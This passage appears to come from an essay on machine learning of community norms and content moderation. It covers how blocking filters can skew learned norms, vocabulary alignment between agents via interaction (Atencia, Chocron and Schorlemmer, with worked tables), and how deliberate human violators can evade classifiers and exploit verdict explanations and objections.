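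If they do leave, a learning system could mistake their departure for a change of opinion. Suppose 40 of a forum's 100 members find the greeting acceptable and 60 don't. The filter keeps blocking it, so half of the 40 leave. The share who find it acceptable falls from 40% to 25% (20 of 80). A system that tracked members' judgements would register that the community had become stricter, although nobody had changed their mind. In one sense it would be right, because the remaining members are stricter as a group, but the filter would have helped to create the norm it was supposed to learn.

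### Learning words by using them

A newcomer to an open system may not understand what its members are saying. Software agents from different designers can use different words for the same things, and a person who joins a forum may not know its slang. Everyone could agree on definitions first, but they would need a common language to discuss them.

Atencia and Schorlemmer, in *An Interaction-Based Approach to Semantic Alignment*, treat a successful conversation as evidence of shared meanings, which are usually treated as a precondition. An agent that hears an unknown word guesses its meaning from among the things it would expect to hear at that point and carries on. If the conversation reaches what each agent considers a proper end, the agent becomes more confident in its guess.

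*Vocabulary Alignment in Open and Heterogeneous Interactions* (Chocron, 2017) gives the example of an English-speaking customer and an Italian waiter. Both know how ordering a drink works, including that the waiter will ask about the colour if the customer orders wine. The customer says "wine" and the waiter replies "colore". The customer doesn't know the word, but can tell that it doesn't mean "do you want a drink?", because that question would make no sense at this point.

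The later article *Vocabulary Alignment in Openly Specified Interactions* (Chocron and Schorlemmer, 2020) describes a simple way to keep track of such clues. The agent cuts its confidence in each impossible meaning by 30%, then rescales its confidence values to add up to 1. Suppose the customer thinks "colore" is equally likely to mean "to drink", "colour" or "size". The reply rules out "to drink", and a later conversation rules out "size".

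| Meaning of "colore" | At first | After the reply | After the later conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| To drink | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Colour | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Size | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The agent doesn't completely rule out a meaning that seems impossible, because an earlier misunderstanding may make it seem that way. If the waiter has misheard "water" as wine, and customers may order only one kind of alcohol, then "beer" will seem to mean something other than beer. In a more careful version of the method, the agent checks which rule the meaning would break, and lowers its confidence in that meaning according to how sure it was of the earlier word.

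In the first version of this work, Chocron and Schorlemmer (2017) tested both methods on randomly generated tasks with a vocabulary of ten words. The table shows how many conversations the agents needed before their translations reached an F-score of 0.8.

| Rules in each task | Simple method | Method that checks the broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not reached in 200 | 139 |
| 8 | 187 | 87 |
| 10 | 101 | 57 |
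| 12 | 47 | 33 |

More rules made learning faster, because they excluded more meanings. In Atencia and Schorlemmer's experiments, which used a different kind of task, agents needed up to 256 conversations to reach a success rate of about 80%. These are large numbers of conversations for learning ten words or so, though software agents can rehearse with little effort. In the 2020 experiments, a newcomer could learn even from a partner that interpreted its words at random. Starting with a partly wrong dictionary did a lot of harm, and agents did better with a short list of translations than with a longer one that contained more mistakes.

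A similar approach might help a newcomer learn slang. If members open conversations with a word that is an insult elsewhere, and their friends reply warmly, the word is probably a greeting in that community. Chocron and Schorlemmer suggest that an agent could learn new expressions on social media just by analysing how people use them.

The method is poorly suited to a disputed slur because it assumes that people use their words consistently, and the same slur can be a greeting in one post and an attack in the next. It also assumes that both sides already agree on how the conversation should go, and Chocron notes that there is nothing to learn if their rules differ significantly. Agents that infer norms from sanctions or compliance need to recognise what others are doing before they can learn the rules, whereas the agents in the restaurant know the rules and learn the words. Someone who joins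 an unfamiliar forum may know neither the rules nor the words, and may have to ask.

### Violations that people intend

Chocron and Schorlemmer also assume that a partner won't knowingly break the rules or leave before the task is finished. A hostile participant may do both. Members of a hate group may also give an innocent word a hateful meaning so that outsiders will misread it, and an agent that learned from their conversations with outsiders would learn the innocent meaning.

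Freitas dos Santos and colleagues similarly assume that violations on Wikipedia are unintentional, and their plan to explain verdicts to members depends on this. An explanation can help a newcomer who didn't know that a word was offensive to rewrite the post and stay. But someone who meant to attack another member can use the same explanation to evade the filter.

Deliberate evasion can also look like a change in the norm. Suppose 38 of the 512 edits in a typical block are attacks, and half of the attackers learn to word their attacks so that neither the classifier nor the members flag them. The ratio of recorded violations to regular edits falls from 0.08 to 0.04. The 2022 algorithms treat a fall of about that size as a sign of concept drift, even though the community hasn't become more tolerant.

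Objections become less informative too. Authors acting in good faith will often accept the verdict when they have made a mistake, so their objections are evidence that the filter was wrong. But a deliberate violator loses nothing by objecting every time. A forum could give more weight to members with a good record, but newcomers have no record, and they are among the people whose posts the filter is most likely to misclassify. It might do better to separate the decision to restore a post from the decision to train on the correction. A person could review any blocked post whose author objects, however new the account, and restore it if the objection is sound. The system would train on the correction only after established members from different sides of the forum had agreed with it.
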